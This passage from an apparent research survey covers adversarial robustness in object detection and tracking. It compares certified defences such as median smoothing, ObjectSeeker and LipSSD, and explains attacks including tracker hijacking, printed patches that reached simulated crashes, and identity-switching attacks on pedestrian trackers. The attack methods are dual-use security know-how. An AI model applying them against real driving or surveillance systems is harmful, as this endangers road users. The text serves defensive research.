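| 5 pixels | 7.2 pixels | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 15 pixels | 21.6 pixels | 0.32 | 0 |

A box counts as certifiably correct if its lowest IoU is at least 0.5 and its label cannot change. Small objects are much harder to certify because the same spread in pixels lowers their IoU more.

In practice, the percentiles have to be estimated from a limited number of copies. Chiang and colleagues used 2,000 and widened the limits until each held with 99.999% confidence. By a normal approximation, that means using roughly the 100th and 1,900th sorted values instead of the 150th and 1,850th.

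### Sorting the boxes

A median needs 2,000 values for the same edge of the same object, but a detector returns its boxes as a list of varying length and order. If it misses the first of three objects in one noisy copy, the other two move up one place in the list, and the median mixes the edges of different objects.

Chiang and colleagues reduced the confusion by sorting boxes by position instead of confidence. They also divided them into separate lists by class and by location in a 3-by-3 grid, so that a missed dog doesn't disturb the list of cars. Because the detector had never trained on such noisy images, they removed most of the noise from each copy before running it. These are the results for YOLOv3 on COCO, where certified AP is a lower limit on AP under any attack within the budget:

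| Version | AP, clean images | Certified AP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector | 48.7 | none |
| Smoothed, one list sorted by confidence | 17.6 | 1.2 |
| Smoothed, one list sorted by position | 21.5 | 1.2 |
| Smoothed, lists by class and location, sorted by position | 32.0 | 4.2 |
| The same without noise removal | 9.5 | 0.4 |

Even the best version lost a third of its clean score and guaranteed very little. The budget, an ℓ2 norm of 0.36, is also tiny. Spread evenly over a 300-by-300-pixel colour image, it changes each value by less than 0.2 out of 255. Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, a related two-stage detector, were slightly more accurate than YOLOv3 before smoothing but had certified scores below 2.

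The true robustness is probably higher than 4.2, because recall fell by only 1.1% when Chiang and colleagues attacked the smoothed detector with 20 steps of DAG. However, they estimated each gradient from five noisy copies, so a more careful attack might do more damage.

The method is too slow for driving because it runs the detector 2,000 times per image. At the original SSD's speed of 59 images a second, one smoothed detection would take 34 seconds. Later work has still reused the idea. For example, *COMMIT* (2024) applies it to the IoU of boxes from systems that combine several sensors.

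### Guarantees against a single patch

A patch changes a few pixels by a large amount, so it easily exceeds such a small ℓ2 budget. Certified patch defences instead rely on the patch covering only part of the image.

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) adds a second network that predicts only whether each position in the image contains an object. Each of its features depends on a small region of the image, which limits how many features one patch can corrupt. If this network finds an object where the ordinary detector has no box, the system raises an alert. Whatever pattern the attacker uses, the system will either detect at least part of a certified object or raise an alert, though the alert doesn't give the object's location.

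*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) avoids alerts by hiding the patch from the detector. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image and masks each side of each line in turn, which makes 120 partly masked images. If a patch lies entirely to the left of a vertical line, masking the left side removes it, and the attacker then cannot influence what the detector finds on the right.

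The detector also runs on the unmasked image, so the method has to remove duplicate boxes without letting an attacker exploit this step. It discards a box from a masked image only if a box of the same class from the unmasked image covers more than 60% of it. Suppose an object covers 10,000 pixels and a masked image yields a box over 6,000 of them. An attacker could get this box discarded by creating a false box in the unmasked image, but the false box would have to cover more than 3,600 pixels of the object, so some box would still mark the object.

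The table gives the share of all objects with a guarantee against one square patch covering 1% of the image, which is about 43 pixels wide in an image of 500 by 375. Both defences used the same detector, with confidence thresholds that let it find 80% of objects in clean VOC images and 60% in COCO:

| Dataset and defence | Patch far from object | Patch close to object | Patch on object |
|---|---|---|---|
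| VOC, DetectorGuard | 31.2% | 23.0% | 10.4% |
| VOC, ObjectSeeker | 70.8% | 58.0% | 26.9% |
| COCO, DetectorGuard | 11.4% | 6.8% | 2.4% |
| COCO, ObjectSeeker | 37.5% | 27.4% | 14.2% |

These figures don't require the label to be correct. ObjectSeeker can also guarantee the label, but this lowers its share by about 2 to 4 points. ObjectSeeker lowers AP on clean images by only about one point.

The guarantee is weaker than the usual standard for detection, because a box that touches any part of the object counts. It is weakest for patches on the object, which is where someone trying to evade detection would wear one. It also covers only one patch. Two would require pairs of masks, and 120 masks make more than 7,000 pairs. Xiang and colleagues reached 25 images a second on VOC with eight graphics cards and further optimisation.

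### Verifying runway detectors

Formal verification proves that a network behaves correctly for every input within a budget, without random sampling. Runway detection for aircraft is a convenient test case because an image usually contains only one object of one class.

*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) does this in two steps. First, existing software propagates the range of possible pixel values through the network to get a range for each edge of the predicted box. The second step, which is the paper's contribution, computes the lowest possible IoU from these ranges.

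The obvious way to find the lowest possible IoU is to bound the overlap and the predicted box's area separately, but the result is too low because no box has both the smallest overlap, which occurs when the box shrinks, and the largest area, which occurs when it grows. If a runway fills a square 100 pixels wide and each edge of the predicted box can lie up to 10 pixels from its correct position, the smallest overlap is 80 × 80 = 6,400 pixels and the largest box is 120 × 120 = 14,400. Together these give an IoU of 6,400 / (10,000 + 14,400 − 6,400), or 0.36. Cohen and colleagues show that IoU rises as any edge moves towards its correct position, so the exact minimum is at one of the same 16 corner cases that median smoothing checks. In this example it is 0.64, which is enough to certify the box.

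They tested both calculations on 40 simulated images of a runway in Reykjavík from the LARD dataset. With noise of up to 0.0006 on each pixel value, the exact method certified 75.0% of the boxes and the simpler one 2.8%. At 0.0008, the exact method certified only 27.8%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.0008 is about a fifth of one brightness level out of 255, and the usual budget is 8 levels, about forty times larger. Their network was also tiny, with three convolutional layers and a single output box, so it needed no non-maximum suppression.

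Results were again weakest for small objects. When the simulated aircraft was far from the runway, a slight change in brightness could lower the guaranteed IoU to 0.34.

A landing system also has to locate the runway's corners within the detected box, and the combined guarantee is limited by the weaker step. Cohen and colleagues could certify every box at a noise level of 0.0002, but earlier work had fully certified the corner-finding step only at 0.00000001.

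Training a network with verification in mind may make it easier to verify. Lébé and colleagues describe Nirala and Sarkar's 2025 detector, a modified YOLOv2 trained and certified on runway images of 128 by 128 pixels, but still consider formal verification inapplicable to large detectors.

In *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) report that even basic range calculations for YOLO may need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory with images of 640 by 640 pixels. They therefore use random perturbations to estimate the range of outputs, then use an optimisation solver to check whether non-maximum suppression leaves a correct box for every output in that range. This method can test full-sized detectors such as YOLO11.

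With 37,000 samples for each object, the method can establish with 98% confidence that at least 98% of random perturbations leave the object detected. In a check using a million random perturbations of up to 2/255, 99.4% of the objects it certified for the largest YOLO11 model were robust. The guarantee is useful for sensor noise but gives little assurance against deliberate attacks, because an attacker can search for the rare harmful perturbations.

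*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) uses another statistical method, conformal prediction, to add a margin to each box so that it contains the runway at a chosen rate. The method assumes that new images resemble those used to set the margin, which an attacker can make false.

Most of these methods also need the object's true box to certify a detection. They can measure what share of a labelled test set is safe, but a pilot or driver can't use them to check whether the current detection is safe.

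### Limiting the Lipschitz constant

A network's Lipschitz constant $L$ is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input:

$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. Twenty layers that can each double a change could together multiply it by about a million. If every layer has a constant of 1, the network can't amplify a change.

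For a classifier, this gives a certificate. When $L$ is 1, the gap between two class scores can change by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation. If the correct class leads by 3, no perturbation with a norm below 3/√2, or about 2.1, can alter the label.

Lébé and colleagues applied these limits to SSD and named the result LipSSD. A convolution multiplies its input by a matrix, whose largest singular value is the most it can stretch any input. Capping only this value would keep the constant at 1, but smaller singular values would shrink useful signals. A signal halved by each of ten layers would end up at a thousandth of its original strength. LipSSD therefore pushes all singular values towards 1. It rescales the matrix $M$ so that none exceeds 1, then repeats this step:

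$$M_{t+1} = \tfrac{3}{2}M_t - \tfrac{1}{2}M_t M_t^{\top} M_t$$

Each step turns a singular value $s$ into $1.5s - 0.5s^3$. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 1.00. A final scaling factor accounts for the overlap between the image regions that a convolution processes.

The other layers need changes too. The usual activation function, ReLU, discards part of the signal by replacing negative numbers with zero. LipSSD instead uses GroupSort, which sorts the numbers within small groups without changing their values. It also replaces most pooling layers, which summarise neighbouring values.

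LipSSD leaves the layers that predict box positions unconstrained, because researchers don't yet know how well Lipschitz networks can predict continuous values such as coordinates. It therefore offers no certificate. Limits on the class scores might guarantee that a default box keeps its label, but its predicted position could still move off the object. A certificate would also need a separate proof for non-maximum suppression. Lébé and colleagues therefore measured robustness with attacks, as the work on adversarial training does.

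### What LipSSD scored

They also trained SLipSSD, a version that multiplies each convolution's output by a scaling factor. This improves accuracy but raises the Lipschitz constant. The mAP scores below are for an ℓ2 budget of 3 on VOC and 1 on KITTI, the street scenes:

| Dataset and detector | Clean images | Classification attack | Box attack | Vanishing attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, SSD | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
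| VOC, SLipSSD | 65.1 | 7.4 | 16.4 | 19.5 |
| VOC, LipSSD | 56.6 | 16.6 | 33.2 | 37.4 |
| KITTI, SSD | 79.8 | 22.9 | 27.5 | 32.7 |
| KITTI, SLipSSD | 80.0 | 53.8 | 63.8 | 76.3 |
| KITTI, LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 75.9 |

On VOC, LipSSD lost 22 points on clean images, about as much as MTD and CWAT lost in their original tests. On KITTI, SLipSSD became much more robust without losing clean accuracy. Results were similar on the runway images of *LARD 2.0* (2026), where SLipSSD scored 95.4 on clean images and SSD scored 95.1, though SLipSSD still scored only 17.2 under the classification attack.

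Lébé and colleagues suggest that robustness is harder to achieve on a dataset as varied as VOC. Another likely cause is that LipSSD's constraints prevent it from starting with ordinary ImageNet weights, so it must learn everything from the detection data. They propose pretraining a constrained backbone on ImageNet, much as Li and colleagues did with adversarial training.

The KITTI budget is very small. Spread evenly over an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, it changes each value by about 0.14 out of 255. At a larger budget of 3, LipSSD scored 48.9 under the box attack, SLipSSD 34.4 and the standard SSD 7.0.

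The balance between accuracy and robustness also depends on a number $\tau$ in the labelling loss:

$$\ell_\tau = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\text{CE}\left(\tau f(x),\, y\right)$$

CE is cross-entropy and $f(x)$ gives the class scores. With two classes and $\tau = 10$, if the correct class scores 1 higher than the other, its probability is already above 99.9%, so training does little to widen the gap. With $\tau = 1$, the same gap gives a probability of 73%, and training keeps widening it. An ordinary network can widen the gap by enlarging its weights, but a constrained one has to learn features that separate the classes better. Lower values of $\tau$ made SLipSSD less accurate but more robust, even to attacks on box positions.

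The approach also worked on FCOS. On KITTI, its clean score fell from 78.7 to 74.7, while its score under the classification attack rose from 35.1 to 69.0. The approach cannot yet be applied to detection transformers because limiting the Lipschitz constant of their attention layers is an open problem.

LipSSD takes about twice as long to train as SSD but runs at the same speed, because its trained weights can be used in ordinary convolutions. This speed makes it far more practical for a vehicle than smoothing or masking.

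### Combining it with adversarial training

Lébé and colleagues also trained SSD and SLipSSD with MTD, the multi-task method from 2019, and tested them on VOC with a larger ℓ2 budget of 5. MTD trains against the classification and box attacks, so the other four attacks in the table were new to the detectors:

| Attack | SLipSSD | SSD with MTD | SLipSSD with MTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 65.1 | 64.1 | 61.2 |
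| Classification | 2.7 | 16.8 | 13.2 |
| Box | 7.2 | 33.3 | 31.9 |
| DAG | 0.7 | 15.1 | 20.3 |
| Fabrication | 8.3 | 32.6 | 36.2 |
| Vanishing | 7.3 | 33.1 | 34.7 |
| Mislabelling | 13.6 | 38.4 | 53.7 |

Adversarial training contributed most of the robustness. SSD with MTD was nearly as accurate as SLipSSD on clean images and much stronger under every attack. Adding the Lipschitz limits lowered the scores slightly for the two attacks used in training and raised them for the other four, by 15.3 points for mislabelling and by 1.6 to 5.2 points for the rest. Lébé and colleagues did not report combining MTD with LipSSD, the more tightly constrained version.

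## Following one object through a video

Someone marks an object in the first frame of a video, and a single-object tracker has to find it again in every later frame. Drones and surveillance cameras use such trackers to follow a person or a car. A tracker depends on its own earlier output, so a mistake in one frame can affect the next, which doesn't happen with a detector because it processes each image from scratch.

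Researchers have applied adversarial training to trackers and to filters, separate networks that clean each frame before the tracker processes it. Filters have scored better, but mostly in tests where the attacker didn't account for the filter.

### How a tracker works

Most of the trackers in this research are Siamese, meaning that they process two images with the same backbone. One is the template, a crop around the object in the first frame. The other is the search area, a larger crop from the current frame, centred on the object's last predicted position. The tracker compares the two and, much like a detector, outputs scores for "object" and "background" at each position, along with the offsets of a box. It returns the best-scoring box and centres the next search area on it.

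In some benchmarks, such as OTB100, UAV123 and LaSOT, the tracker starts once and runs to the end of the video. Their success score is the share of frames in which the IoU between the predicted and true boxes exceeds a threshold, averaged over many thresholds. Precision is the share of frames in which the centre of the predicted box is close enough to the correct position. In the VOT benchmarks, a tracker that loses its object is restarted. Their metrics are accuracy (the average IoU while tracking works), a failure rate, and expected average overlap (EAO), which reflects both.

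### Why small errors add up

Suppose the search area extends 100 pixels to each side of its centre, and the object stands still. In each frame, an attack makes the tracker place its box 15 pixels to the right of the previous one. After seven frames, about a quarter of a second of video, the box is 105 pixels off and the object's centre is outside the search area. Even if the attack then stops, the tracker can't find the object unless the object happens to end up inside the search area again.

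Restarting the tracker hides some of this damage. It can even make accuracy rise under attack, as Nourilenjan Nokabadi, Lalonde and Gagné (2024) found in *Reproducibility Study on Adversarial Attacks Against Robust Transformer Trackers*. They tested the TransT-SEG tracker with the IoU Attack, which uses only the tracker's predicted boxes and no gradients. The share of the video that it tracked successfully fell from 77% to 57%, but its accuracy rose from 0.472 to 0.495. Accuracy probably rose because the tracker lost the object in the hardest stretches, which then no longer counted towards the average.

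### An attack that carries over between frames

Jia, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Tracking against Adversarial Attacks*, proposed both an attack and a defence. Later papers call the attack RTAA. It targets both outputs of the tracker with this loss:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \sum_{n}\left[L_{\text{cls}}(y_n) - L_{\text{cls}}(y_n^*) + \lambda\left(L_{\text{box}}(b_n) - L_{\text{box}}(b_n^*)\right)\right]$$

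The sum covers the candidate boxes $n$ in the search area, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the box loss. The labels $y_n$ and box positions $b_n$ are the ones the attack treats as correct, based on the tracker's prediction in the previous frame. The starred versions are false. The false labels swap "object" and "background", and the false boxes have a random shift and change of size. Raising this loss makes the correct answers less likely and the false ones more likely. (The paper describes the aim as minimising the loss, but its update formula raises it.)

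The attack takes several sign steps per frame, with a budget of 10. It starts each frame with the perturbation from the previous one. Consecutive frames are similar, so the old perturbation probably still works fairly well, and the new steps improve it. On OTB100, this did more damage than attacking each frame separately.

Attacking the box output did more damage than attacking the labels, and attacking both did the most. This makes sense because a misplaced box also shifts the area the tracker searches next. The combined attack lowered the success score of DaSiamRPN, a Siamese tracker, from 0.655 to 0.050. The score of RT-MDNet, which has only a labelling output and keeps retraining itself during the video, fell from 0.643 to 0.131.

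When an attack carries perturbations from one frame to the next, its stated budget can be misleading. SPARK, another attack from 2020, adds up the perturbations of as many as 30 earlier frames. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues used it on the tracker TransT with budgets from 2.55 to 40.8, and it harmed tracking on UAV123 about equally at every budget. Even at the smallest budget, seven frames of one test video had less than 50% structural similarity to the originals, so the changes were easy to see.

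### Estimating the perturbation and subtracting it

Jia and colleagues' defence runs the attack's calculation in reverse. It computes the gradient $r_m$ of the same loss on the incoming frame $x_m$ and moves the pixels the other way:

$$x_{m+1} = x_m - \text{Trunc}(\beta\, r_m)$$

$\text{Trunc}$ limits the size of each step, and $\beta$ is a constant. The method needs no training. It changes each pixel value by at most 5 in total, and it starts each frame with part of the previous frame's correction.

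In effect, the defence changes the frame to make the tracker's previous box look more plausible. This can undo an attack that pushes the tracker away from a correct box, but if the previous box was wrong, the same change may keep the tracker in the wrong place.

These are the scores on VOT-2018:

| Video | DaSiamRPN, EAO | DaSiamRPN, accuracy | DaSiamRPN, failure rate | RT-MDNet, EAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
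| Clean | 0.380 | 0.585 | 0.272 | 0.176 |
| Random noise | 0.223 | 0.571 | 0.529 | 0.137 |
| Attacked | 0.097 | 0.536 | 1.447 | 0.076 |
| Attacked, with defence | 0.195 | 0.579 | 0.674 | 0.110 |
| Clean, with defence | 0.384 | 0.584 | 0.253 | 0.179 |

The defence recovered about a third of the EAO that each tracker had lost. The paper reports a much larger recovery on OTB100, but the defended score is higher than the clean one and seems to come from a different measure. Random noise of the same size reduced DaSiamRPN's EAO by 41%, whereas it barely affected the detectors in the tests of DAG and RAP.

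The defence lowered precision on clean video when used with another tracker, which it had not seemed to do before. In *LRR*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran the official code with SiamRPN++, a newer Siamese tracker, and precision on clean OTB100 videos fell from 91.4% to 72.0%. The defence took 215 milliseconds per frame, compared with 16 for the tracker itself.

### AADN: training a filter against both losses

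Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Tracking Robustness with Auxiliary Adversarial Defense Networks*, trained a filter in advance instead of computing a correction for every frame. Their method, AADN, uses a U-Net, a network that takes in an image and returns one of the same size. The training problem is:

$$\min_\theta \max_\delta\; \left(L_{\text{cls}} + L_{\text{box}}\right)\left(f(z,\, D_\theta(x+\delta))\right)$$

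Here $f$ is the tracker, $z$ the template, $x$ the search area and $D_\theta$ the filter. Training changes only the filter's weights $\theta$ and leaves the tracker as it is. Each training step has four parts:

1. Add random noise to the search area, with a budget of 2.5.
2. Run the filter and tracker, and compute the gradient of the summed loss with respect to the image.
3. Add one sign step of size 2.5 to the noise.
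4. Run both networks on the new image and update the filter.

The formula has no projection step, so a pixel value can end up 5 away from its original level. The gradient passes through both the filter and the tracker, so the filter is trained against attacks computed with the filter in place.

The attack raises the sum of the two losses, although the multi-task method for detectors was designed to avoid adding them together. Here the sum worked slightly better than either loss alone. Under attack, the success score on OTB100 was 0.559 for a filter trained on both losses, 0.550 for one trained on the labelling loss alone and 0.545 for one trained on the box loss alone.

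A second filter, trained in the same way, cleans the template. The main tests used SiamRPN++ and included CSA, an attack that uses a trained network to generate perturbations in a single pass. For the adaptive version, Wu and colleagues retrained this network on the filter and tracker together. These are the results with both the template and the search area under attack:

| Benchmark and score | Clean, no filter | Clean, AADN | CSA, no filter | CSA, AADN | Adaptive CSA, AADN |
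|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTB100, success | 0.695 | 0.644 | 0.324 | 0.559 | 0.403 |
| LaSOT, success | 0.496 | 0.455 | 0.168 | 0.337 | 0.221 |
| VOT2018, EAO | 0.352 | 0.248 | 0.073 | 0.140 | 0.109 |

On OTB100, the filter recovered 63% of the loss caused by the ordinary attack but only 21% of the loss caused by the adaptive attack. Against the adaptive attack, it recovered 16% on LaSOT and 13% on VOT2018. When the attack and the filter covered only the search area, the failure rate on VOT2018 was 1.573 under the adaptive attack with the filter, higher than the 1.147 under the ordinary attack without it.

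The template was easier to protect. When both the attack and the filter were limited to the template, success on OTB100 was 0.665 under the ordinary attack and 0.650 under the adaptive one. The template filter barely affected scores on unattacked video.

Even the adaptive results may overstate the defence's robustness. CSA computes its perturbation in one pass, and a gradient attack that optimises each frame against both networks might do more damage. Wu and colleagues also adapted the IoU Attack, but the adapted version did less damage than the original, leaving a success score of 0.627 on OTB100 rather than 0.618. An attacker who knows about the filter could always use the original attack, so the adapted version can't have been a strong one.

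AADN also works with other trackers without retraining, but the gains are much smaller than with SiamRPN++. Under the IoU Attack, it raised success by 0.027 for SiamRPN, 0.023 for SiamMask and 0.019 for OCEAN. The gain for SiamRPN++ on OTB100 was 0.119. The filters are fast enough for live video, although using both slowed SiamRPN++ from 107 frames a second to 68.

### Training the tracker or filtering its input

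Like AADN, LRR is a trained filter, but it learns to restore the original pixels instead of the tracker's outputs. Chen, Ren and colleagues trained it on about 490,000 short image sequences with FGSM perturbations. It reconstructs the search area from five consecutive frames, guided by a text label for the object. Even without the text label, using five frames instead of one raised precision under the IoU Attack from 78.7% to 84.0%.

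They compared LRR with adversarial training of the tracker itself. The table shows precision on OTB100 for SiamRPN++, in per cent:

| Defence | Clean | RTAA | IoU Attack | CSA | SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 32.7 | 75.9 | 47.2 | 69.8 |
| Tracker trained on FGSM examples | 85.1 | 53.5 | 77.6 | 60.7 | 69.6 |
| Tracker trained on PGD examples | 81.8 | 50.2 | 76.8 | 62.3 | 61.0 |
| Tracker trained on CSA examples | 84.3 | 52.2 | 77.2 | 80.9 | 65.1 |
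| Subtracting the estimated perturbation | 72.0 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 31.6 | 60.6 |
| Shrinking to 30% and enlarging again | 82.7 | 80.2 | 74.9 | 83.0 | 85.4 |
| LRR | 87.8 | 86.9 | 85.3 | 89.4 | 89.3 |

Training the tracker on CSA examples worked well against CSA but made SPARK slightly more harmful. LRR did best under every attack. However, simply shrinking the search area and enlarging it again raised precision under RTAA from 32.7% to 80.2%. The attacks targeted the tracker alone, and their perturbations were evidently easy to disrupt. A filter's high scores in this test are therefore weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who knows about it. Simple filters don't stop all such attacks either. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) reports that three of them hardly helped trackers that follow several objects.

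The comparison may also underrate adversarial training. Chen, Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the trackers on a mix of clean and adversarial examples, an approach that left segmentation models with almost no robustness. They don't mention starting from a robust backbone, which made the largest difference for detectors. A fairer test would train a tracker from a robust backbone and attack the filter and tracker as one network.

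### Transformer trackers

Newer trackers use transformers to compare the template with the search area. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues attacked three of them and several older trackers on GOT-10k, a collection of 180 test videos. The scores are the average overlap between predicted and real boxes:

| Tracker | Clean | IoU Attack | RTAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN (not a transformer) | 0.406 | 0.364 | 0.032 |
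| TransT | 0.723 | 0.532 | 0.048 |
| MixFormer | 0.696 | 0.625 | not applicable |
| ROMTrack | 0.729 | 0.597 | not applicable |

RTAA needs label scores and box offsets for many candidate boxes. MixFormer and ROMTrack don't provide these, so the study could test them only with weaker attacks that don't use their gradients. It concludes that trackers with deeper links between template and search area are more robust. The evidence for this is weak, because SiamRPN also lost only a tenth of its score under the IoU Attack but almost all of it under RTAA. A white-box attack designed for the outputs of MixFormer and ROMTrack could be just as harmful to them. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists one white-box attack designed specifically for transformer trackers, TrackPGD from 2024.

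Attacks now also target trackers built on SAM 2, a model that outlines objects in video. *Distractors are the Real Enemy* (2026) tests whether perturbations made for one such tracker also work on others. Raising the attack's step size from 1 to 2 lowered the average segmentation score from 66.5 to 51.0 in one of two settings, but the smaller step did slightly more damage in the other.

Some transformer trackers for drones save computation by skipping layers when a frame looks easy. *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to produce perturbations that reverse these decisions, so that the tracker skips layers it needs and runs ones it would have skipped. A tiny change can reverse a decision that is close to its threshold. With a perturbation budget of about 6, the attack lowered the success score of one such tracker, AVTrack, from 65.0 to 8.2 on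 the drone benchmark DTB70, while random noise lowered it only to 61.8.

RTAA ignores the skipping decisions but still lowered AVTrack's score to 12.4, so layer skipping is not the only weakness. The larger difference between RTAA and the new attack is speed. The system processed 4.6 frames a second under RTAA and 62.5 under the new attack, which makes the new attack more practical on live video. Liang and colleagues suggest adversarial training as a possible defence, along with making the skipping decisions random or gradual.

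## Tracking many objects at once

A self-driving car has to keep track of every vehicle and pedestrian around it, including those that appear partway through a video. A multi-object tracker gives each object an identity number and a track, which records its position and velocity. The car's planning software relies on these tracks, so a detector error affects planning only if it changes a track.

### How trackers tolerate detector errors

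Most driving systems use tracking by detection, in which a detector processes each frame and a separate program links the detected boxes over time. For each track, a Kalman filter predicts the next box from the object's past position and velocity. The program compares predicted boxes with detected ones, usually by IoU, and chooses the pairing with the smallest total mismatch. It then updates each matched track with its detected box.

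Two thresholds filter out brief errors. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, cite earlier work whose suggested settings, at 30 frames a second, start a track after 6 frames of detections and delete it after 60 frames without a match. Many real systems use lower values. The table shows the chance of a long enough run of errors if an attack works independently on each frame:

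| Success rate per frame | 60 misses in a row | 5 misses in a row | 6 false detections in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 30% | 90% | 89% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 59% | 53% |
| 50% | almost 0% | 3% | 2% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack that only hides an object must work on more than 98% of frames (from 59/60). The exact requirement is less clear because frames are not independent. A patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next, since the view has hardly changed, so long runs of successful frames are more likely than the table implies. Creating a false track is also much easier than deleting a real one.

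### Tracker hijacking

Jia and colleagues found a way to avoid the long run of misses. Their attack, tracker hijacking, gives an existing track a false velocity:

1. The attack hides the object's real box and creates a similar one, shifted slightly in a chosen direction.
2. The false box still overlaps the predicted one, so the tracker matches it to the object's track. The Kalman filter infers that the object is moving in the chosen direction.
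3. The filter keeps moving the track that way. If the attack continues for another frame or two, it only has to hide the real box.
4. When the real box returns, it is too far from the track to match. The false track can survive for 60 frames, while the real object has no track for 6.

The attack uses the largest shift $\delta$ that the tracker will accept:

$$\max_{\delta}\; M(b+\delta,\, T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad M(b+\delta,\, T) \le \lambda$$

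Here $b$ is the real box, $T$ the predicted one, $M$ the cost of matching two boxes and $\lambda$ the highest cost at which the tracker accepts a match.

Suppose a stationary car's box is 100 pixels wide and the tracker accepts any IoU of at least 0.3. A false box 50 pixels to the right has an IoU of 0.33, so it matches. If the filter moves the track by 40 pixels and infers a velocity of 30 pixels per frame, its next prediction is 70 pixels off. The real box then has an IoU of only 0.18 with the prediction, so it no longer matches after a single attacked frame. A filter that gives new detections less weight might move the track by 25 pixels and infer a velocity of 10 pixels per frame. The IoU would then be 0.48, and the track would return to the car unless the attack continued.

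This attack relies on the same motion prediction that carries a track through a few random missed detections. Random errors in box position mostly cancel out, but an attacker can choose an error that looks like real movement, which the tracker's motion filter then extends into later frames.

Jia and colleagues describe two dangerous uses. In a move-in attack, a parked car seems to pull into the road, and the false track, which lasts up to two seconds, could trigger an emergency stop. In a move-out attack, the car ahead seems to leave the lane and has no track for 0.2 seconds, during which a vehicle travelling at 72 km/h covers 4 metres.

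They tested the attack on 20 driving clips, chosen by hand from a random sample of 100, with YOLOv3 as the detector. It needed two or three frames on average. One frame was enough in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on the filter's settings, and three were enough almost every time. An attack that only hid the object succeeded at most about 25% of the time unless it lasted long enough for the tracker to delete the track.

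These success rates count only frames in which the attack had already fooled the detector as intended. The attack was also digital and computed a new pattern for each frame, whereas the pattern on a printed patch can't change between frames.

### From digital hijacking to a printed patch

Creating the false box was the hard part of the 2019 attack. *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested the whole attack against the tracker from Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. The attack succeeded 24.8% of the time with three detectors and 8.3% with a fourth, YOLOX.

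The original attack sums two losses, one for hiding the real box and one for creating the false box. The object disappeared when the second loss had too little weight, and either nothing changed or several boxes appeared when it had too much. This resembles the conflict between labelling and box losses that led Zhang and Wang to attack them separately. Ma and colleagues' attack first adjusts the confidence scores until the detector returns the false box instead of the real one, then corrects the false box's position and shape.

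The attack also searches for the best place on the vehicle for the patch. With a limited number of attack steps, this raised the success rate from 20% for random positions to 85%. In the full test of four detectors combined with four trackers, the attack succeeded 98.1% of the time and needed 2.8 frames on average.

Ma and colleagues then put a printed patch, 74 cm on a side, on the back of a real car, and it hijacked the track in 31 of 40 videos. To estimate the effect on driving, they fed the resulting track positions into Apollo in a driving simulator. The simulated vehicle made an unnecessary emergency stop in 91% of move-in runs and crashed in 71% of move-out runs, so even a short gap in tracking can be dangerous. They also tried five simple image filters as defences. Median blur helped somewhat but made the detector less accurate on ordinary images.

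### Switching two people's identities

In a crowd, an attacker can also make two tracks swap objects. When two people overlap, *Tracklet-Switch* (TraSw) moves each person's detected box towards the other's track. If the tracker also compares appearance, the attack makes each person's features resemble those stored for the other. The tracker then updates each track with the wrong person, so the swap can last until the end of the video.

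Lin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers*, tested it on ByteTrack, which keeps lost tracks for about 30 frames. They used pedestrian videos from MOT17 and the more crowded MOT20, and allowed each attack at most 20 frames:

| Attack | Success, MOT17 | Success, MOT20 | Average frames in successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
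| Random noise | 4.3% | 4.3% | 7.7 and 7.5 |
| Hiding the person | 70.4% | 61.9% | 6.0 and 7.3 |
| Tracker hijacking | 67.5% | 58.7% | 7.0 and 8.2 |
| TraSw | 91.1% | 94.8% | 4.2 and 3.5 |

Attacks that hid a person for a few frames succeeded far more often than expected from the deletion threshold. They all began when two people overlapped, so a person who reappeared was probably easy to confuse with a neighbour. Tolerating missed detections evidently protects a lone car better than a pedestrian in a crowd.

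Comparing objects' appearance did not protect trackers much either. On MOT20, TraSw succeeded 96.5% of the time against FairMOT, which compares appearance, and 94.0% of the time when it attacked only the boxes.

### Swapping identities by walking

An attacker can cause a swap without altering any image. In *AdvTraj*, the attacker is a pedestrian or driver who moves in a way that the tracker predicts badly. In one version, the attacker runs up behind someone and stops abruptly. The tracker predicts the attacker's position as if the running had continued, which places it near or beyond the other person.

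Suppose the target's predicted position is 100 pixels and its real position is 106, while the attacker's are 112 and 98. With the correct identities, the distances between predicted and real positions add up to 6 + 14 = 20 pixels. With the identities swapped, they add up to 2 + 6 = 8, so the tracker swaps them. If the target were exactly at its predicted position, swapping could never give a lower total. The attack therefore also relies on small errors in predicting the target's movement.

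In *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, Wang, Man and colleagues (2025) first tested computer-planned movements in a simulator with perfect detections. The movements always made SORT, the simple tracker used to plan them, swap objects' identities, and they caused swaps in five other trackers 45% to 93% of the time. Without an attack, random crossings caused swaps in at most 16% of cases.

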